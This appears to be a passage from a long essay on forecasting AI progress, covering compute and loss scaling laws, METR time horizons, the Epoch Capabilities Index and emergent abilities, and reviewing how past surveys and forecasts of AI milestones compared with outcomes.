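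At the end of 2024, the trend was also a better guide than people's impressions. Three news organisations had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models, and many people in the industry decided that larger models no longer brought worthwhile gains. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was too early to say so, and that industry leaders had changed their story on very little new information. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later reported that the best score on its index of capabilities had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it had before. Extending the old trend would have underestimated progress, but by less than a forecast based on the news reports.

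### Why many small gains make a smooth line

Many small, partly independent improvements average out, as the steps of a long project do. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold a year on average, through improvements that arrive at random and vary in size. If about one arrives each year, with an average gain of tenfold, the total after three years has a standard deviation of about 2.4 years' worth of progress. If about fifty arrive each year, with an average gain of just under 5%, the standard deviation is only four months' worth. (Both figures assume exponential distributions for the waits and for the sizes.)

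If a chip shortage or a change in funding can make three years of progress take 30% more or less time, it adds an error of about 11 months to the forecast, however many small improvements make up that progress.

Competition smooths the line further, because a chart of the best model at each date combines the work of several companies. The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A delay at one company now hardly shows on the chart, because a rival soon releases something better.

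### Training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year for over a decade, and each main GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 operations for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

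OpenAI was short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve a model. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 10^27 operations would have used about half of the company's graphics processors for three months. He also thought it unrealistic to expect a model a hundred times larger every two years, because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. A model that much larger every three years would require roughly fivefold growth a year, which he considered ambitious but perhaps feasible.

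A forecaster can extend the growth of the industry's computing capacity with some confidence, because data centres take years to build. But the amount of that capacity a company uses for its next model is a business decision, and it stopped following the earlier pattern.

### Prediction error

The scaling laws for language models relate training compute to how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

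In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of compute C:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the two:

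L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training tokens, A and B are constants, and E is the part of the error that no model can remove.

Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used scaling laws to predict the model's final loss accurately from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

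The laws contain no dates, however, and loss has not fallen steadily over time. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, nearly three years after GPT-4, scored almost the same. Then the loss fell steeply in 2026, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major mathematical results. Mowshowitz adds that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured the loss, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

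Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved enormously through *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Pretraining loss does not register these gains. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, and the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the results:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
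|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored well below o1 and o3. A forecaster who predicted every model's loss perfectly and ranked the models by it would have put them in the wrong order.

### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure closer to practical work. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and has each model try every task six times. It then fits a logistic curve, which can take the form

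P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR extrapolated that AI would be able to complete tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

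Progress soon outpaced the seven-month doubling trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, and the trend implied 3.2 hours a year later. In February 2026 METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours, and even the lower end was above the forecast. The comparison is not exact because METR revised its tasks between the two estimates.

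In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, which implies a doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months. Lee warns that this acceleration could be a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, tried to allow for a faster pace by setting her median at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

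Estimates of the current pace still differ. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures, puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. METR has warned since May 2026 that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were getting harder to measure.

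The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If horizons grow tenfold a year, it would shift a forecast date by about four months.

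Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The first objection affects dates less than one might expect. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, and Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%. If both keep growing tenfold a year, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about seven months after the 50% horizon does. METR has too few suitable tasks to measure 99% success, which many jobs would require. The second objection is harder to answer, since METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

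### A combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one kind of task. Epoch AI gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that a model's score is

1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the values together lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests, and add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

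The index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second, both within the range of the direct estimates.

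Even when the slope holds, individual models deviate from the trend. Anthropic fitted a trend of about 13.6 points a year to its best models up to Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the trend, reaching that score about five months early, while Opus 4.7 was only about one point above. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to half a year of progress.

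Nobody knows whether the points are equal in size. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. This undermines claims that AI is getting better "twice as fast". It matters less for predicting when a score will reach 170, because that requires only that the score keep rising in the same way.

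### From a level to a date

Translating a score of 170 into a milestone people care about can add years of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to carry out a large research project unaided. They think this requires a time horizon of between one working month and a hundred working months (about eight years). They assume today's horizon is 40 hours, the top of a range that Benjamin Todd estimated from Anthropic's index in late 2026.

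A factor of 100 is log₂(100), or 6.6 doublings. The table shows what that means in years, counting from December 2026.

| Doubling time | One-month horizon | Hundred-month horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | early 2028 | start of 2032 | 3.9 years |
| 5 months (40% faster) | autumn 2027 | mid-2030 | 2.8 years |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | mid-2027 | mid-2029 | 2.0 years |

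The faster the growth, the less uncertainty about the required level affects the forecast date. If a forecaster is unsure of that level by a factor of 100, the date is uncertain by only two years at the fastest of these rates, but would be uncertain by nearly seven if horizons doubled once a year. If the growth rate is uncertain too, the dates run from mid-2027 to the start of 2032, even though every row assumes a perfectly smooth trend.

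The factor of 100 is realistic. Naam compared benchmark horizons with how well AI agents did on real research work inside two companies. At 80% success, he puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If horizons grow tenfold a year, these gaps amount to only about a year and a half of progress. But Naam argues that the gaps are widening, because the real horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

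OpenAI's results look less discouraging at lower success rates. Its *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along a curve like METR's, the horizon doubled roughly every three to five months, about as fast as on the benchmark. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Even one company's research has no single horizon, because success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of coding.

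### Changes of pace from 2024 to 2026

As in many other technologies, the breaks in these trends have mostly been changes of slope rather than isolated jumps. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in its index to April 2024. The index then rose as much in little more than a year as it would have in two years on the earlier trend. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with more reinforcement learning and the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

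The faster growth had not slowed by October 2026, at least at Anthropic. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR spent several weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that its index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much less clear in released models alone, so outsiders extending the public trend would have used too low a rate.

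METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very uncertain about that estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders cannot fully examine the case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI attributed most of its own acceleration in pretraining to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

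Two years of data are consistent with an acceleration caused either by a one-off shift in spending or by AI doing research. The forecast depends on which it is, because the first kind should end when the shift is complete, while the second could keep building as the AI improves.

Forecasters can also easily read too much into the latest data points. After the announcement of Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two* considered what would happen if the time horizon doubled every month. Starting from an estimated 87 hours, the horizon would pass 11,000 hours, more than five working years, by the end of 2026. The essay warned against expecting such a rate to last, and Todd's estimate of the horizon late in the year was 30 to 40 hours.

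### Abilities that appear abruptly

A smooth overall trend can also hide sudden changes in what a model can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many *emergent abilities* of language models, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted these improvements by extending the smaller models' scores.

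In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p scores p^10. As p rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the score goes from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%. With partial credit for each token, the score would rise steadily. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on one large set of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both strict or discontinuous.

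Later work partly restored the original claim. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when performance was scored on a continuous scale. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning small models on a task could reveal an ability before it appeared in ordinary use. They could use this method to anticipate abilities in models trained with up to four times as much compute, about one year of growth at the historical rate.

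Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation makes milestones easier to date only if someone can measure the partial progress. A mathematical proof, like the ten-token answer, either works or fails, and one wrong step can ruin it. A model's reliability at each step may rise smoothly for years while the model proves nothing important, and then a small further gain may be enough for it to succeed. To date that change in advance, a forecaster would need to know both the reliability and the number of steps, and nobody knows how many steps the proof of an unproved theorem will take.

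In Pachocki's account of 2026, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving them one after another. He writes that it was not clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at those levels of loss. He expects further major abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

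### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* is the most ambitious attempt to predict when advanced AI will arrive by extending a trend in compute. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She used several biological comparisons, ranging from the computation a human brain performs while growing up (about 10^24 operations) to all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems (about 10^41). She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for neural networks roughly as powerful as the brain. She then projected when somebody could afford that much compute as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved.

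Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Nobody can score either date yet, but six years of data are enough to check the assumptions behind the 2050 estimate.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, which is a gain of about 1.3-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for language models was 3-fold a year. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, Cotra's rate gives a 5-fold gain and Ho's gives a 730-fold gain. At Cotra's rate, a 730-fold gain would have taken about 24 years. Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's model in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that its largest error was the assumption of slow algorithmic progress.

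Cotra built her forecast on the correct assumption that larger training runs would lead to broadly capable AI, which many researchers doubted in 2020. Her date was off by many years because she got one growth rate wrong, and an error in a growth rate compounds over time.

### How much came from algorithms

In December 2026 Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, which gave compute-based forecasters another reason to revise their figures. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used considerably fewer. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the models' training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

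If GPT-4 used about 10^25 operations in early 2023, fourfold growth a year would put the largest models of late 2026 at nearly 2 × 10^27, about 18 times Kaplan's figure. Kaplan's figure does not show that the largest training runs have stopped growing, because "most" allows for exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

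Correcting the compute estimate changes forecasts because the models' abilities are already known. If a model used a tenth of the compute that a forecaster had assumed, its algorithms must have been ten times as efficient as the forecaster thought. Any milestone the forecaster had tied to an amount of compute should then need only a tenth as much with today's methods. With compute budgets growing fourfold a year, that brings the milestone forward by about 1.7 years. A shortage of chips or power would also delay progress less than a forecast based on compute alone implies.

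Forecasts of algorithmic progress still need to account for compute. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and companies need it to test new methods. Some methods, like the Transformer, also help more in larger training runs. It is largely a matter of convention whether to credit the extra gain to the algorithm or to the compute, but a forecaster who counts it under both will overestimate progress.

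The more AI progress depends on algorithms, the harder it is for outsiders to predict its timing. They can count chips and watch data centres going up, but they usually learn of a better training method only when its effects appear in a released model, if then. Past rates of progress may also be a poor guide if AI takes over more of the research. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining, like the one he saw in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

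## How past forecasts of AI milestones turned out

Forecasters have done best at predicting benchmark scores one year ahead, because they had a recent trend to extend. They have done worse on events several years away. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match people at everything. The errors also depend on who made the forecast and on whether the question was about what AI can do or how people will use it.

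### Benchmark scores a year ahead

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents heard about the survey on X or from the site's newsletter. Epoch AI helped review the results. The last column of the table shows the median predicted gain divided by the actual gain, with both measured from the best scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

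| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Predicted gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
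| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath result involved some luck, because o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers took several weeks to update the figures they showed respondents. On Cybench, some people judged by how hard the tasks looked and ignored the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

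The respondents did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct one, the two- to threefold annual growth that many assumed would have led to a forecast of $19.2 billion at most. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. If it grew by a steady percentage, it passed $16 billion in early August, about five months earlier than forecast.

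The AI Digest's respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters was more cautious and less accurate on the same mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls joining the panel in August 2025 and predicting a score of 32% for the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected even less. The AI Digest's respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025, and AI reached 94% by September 2026.

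LEAP's panellists made a similar error in the spring of 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

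The experts' answer implies a doubling every seven months, almost exactly the trend since 2019. A doubling every four months, close to more recent estimates, would give a year-end figure of about 6.4 hours, near Todd's prediction of 6. The experts' answer was a reasonable extrapolation of the long-run trend, but the trend had already sped up.

### Dated events several years ahead

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

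The forecasters also underestimated AI on three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long passages. The experts gave the results that occurred probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters gave them 9%, 7% and 20%. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them occurring would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But better language models contributed to all four, so the errors were closer to one large misjudgement than to four separate ones.

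Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

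A larger set of milestones comes from surveys of AI researchers, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. That year, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) compared their median dates with events and found that six were too early and six were too late. The researchers correctly expected AI to be able to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. They also expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, but it had not done so by the time of the comparison. Only one milestone, beating the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds*, had not been reached by the date by which the researchers were 90% sure it would be.

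Grace asked a mostly different group of researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022, and this time their forecasts were inaccurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They had also given future dates for three milestones that AI had already reached.

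The count of nine early milestones and no late ones exaggerates the bias. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander checked in 2023. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening, which is stronger evidence of bias. If the forecasts were accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early, and most of those would take longer than a year.

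Alexander suspects that many researchers answered with a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. The second survey came six years after the first, and its typical predicted date was three years later. Someone who always answers "seven years" to a question about essays would have predicted 2023 in the 2016 survey, which was about right, and 2029 in the 2022 survey, which was much too late. This habit would explain how nearly the same method produced one very good survey and one very bad one.

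Results from forecasting platforms also suggest that AI is somewhat harder to forecast than most subjects. Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Alexander notes that the site may simply have chosen harder questions about AI.

Most records of past forecasts come from people answering someone else's questions, but the annual State of AI Report (2026) makes its own predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The misses were mostly errors of timing. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. This had not happened a year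 later, but chips were central to American export controls by 2022.

It is hard to say whether 33 out of 69 is a good score. The report grades its own predictions and attaches no probabilities to them, and many were about unlikely events. A forecaster could get a higher score by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

*What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, was surprisingly accurate. Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, described each year up to 2026 by asking what the obvious next step would be. Collier (2026) reviewed the scenario with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026, though he says he was partly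 lucky with the exact years.

Daniel Kokotajlo was wrong about how some of the developments in his 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", would happen. He expected agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. He also put the fight over chip restrictions in 2024, two years late. The scenario is still a remarkable forecast, but people discuss it because much of it came true, so it is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts usually are.

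### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists and the profession would disappear. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes an interview in which Hinton called the prediction "way early" and gave two reasons. Cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and Hinton had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans. Hinton added that about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans now have federal approval, so he was much closer about the technology's abilities than about the profession's future.

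Self-driving cars also took longer than forecast. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened on time. Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

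A car can give an impressive demonstration long before it is reliable enough to carry passengers without a human driver. Suppose a car needs help once every 100 miles, and a driverless service can tolerate only one failure per million miles. The failure rate must fall by a factor of 10,000, which would take about 13 years even if engineers halved it every year. Someone who took a faultless 50-mile ride at the start could easily think the problem was nearly solved.

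Forecasters were also too optimistic when they predicted construction, costs or public opinion. Kokotajlo expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and he expected far more AI propaganda than anyone has detected. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. In FRI's tournament, the superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

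Forecasters sometimes underestimate how quickly technology spreads. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and the true number is over a billion. Chatbots can spread quickly because they need no new factory near their users and no regulator's approval for each city, and their wrong answers are rarely fatal.

### When AI will match people at everything

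People often complain that long-range forecasts always put human-level AI about twenty years away. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 dated predictions, which most often put it 15 to 25 years away. Muehlhauser found a weaker form of the complaint plausible in 2016. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may choose a date 10 to 50 years away, because an earlier date would require a clear path to the technology and a later one would sound overconfident. He also thought the median forecast date had moved later by about a year each year, judging by eye from a chart of individual and survey forecasts.

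As with the joke about fusion, that movement alone doesn't prove the forecasting was bad. About 70% of the individual forecasts on the chart also came from three narrow groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Results from the large surveys of researchers have moved in the opposite direction. The survey team asks about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

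| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of machines doing every task better | Wait | Even chance that machines could take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the first three dates for high-level machine intelligence. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. Over eight years, the expected date moved 19 years earlier. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

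The last column shows why the exact years deserve little confidence. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, yet in each survey the researchers put full automation of occupations more than fifty years after such a machine. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Some respondents may have read the question about occupations as asking when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

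The form of the question changes the answer. In 2023, half the researchers surveyed gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive by certain fixed years. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since 2022.

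Selection bias is another concern, though perhaps a smaller one. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but only about a tenth of those invited to the latest round replied. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

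Metaculus's forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from 2049 to 2033 in two years, then stopped moving in 2023. The blog post *situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives Metaculus's February 2026 forecast as a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, the same date as three years earlier despite rapid progress in between.

LEAP's experts gave a much later date in their 2026 update, with a median of 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

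Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and both groups gave that an 80% chance. For the experts, a 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption becomes a 40% chance without it, and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, but treating 2050 as the experts' unconditional forecast makes it seem more optimistic than it is.

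A smaller survey in October 2026 produced very different answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive. About 22% said it already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% within three to five. About 4% thought it impossible. Two-thirds of the respondents gave dates that most of LEAP's experts would consider far too early, partly because Cybernews required only that a system match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

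Some of the forecasters with the earliest dates have moved them even earlier. In November 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI, seemed likely in 2027 "after all" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The most influential new evidence was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

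### Bias and scatter

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and, in results published in October 2026, found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main exception, being only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

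*AI 2027* also predicted slightly faster progress than has occurred. Its authors estimate that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. At that rate, an event it placed two years away would take 2.2 to 2.9 years. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

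Of Todd's five scored forecasts, three fell within his stated ranges and two predicted far slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score can rise very quickly after years near zero.

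There is good evidence that forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do between 2022 and 2026. But FRI's tournament, the 2022 researcher survey, LEAP and Todd's review all tested forecasters against the same few years of unusually fast progress. Their agreement shows that the error was widespread, and is only weak evidence about whether forecasters will make it again in the 2030s.

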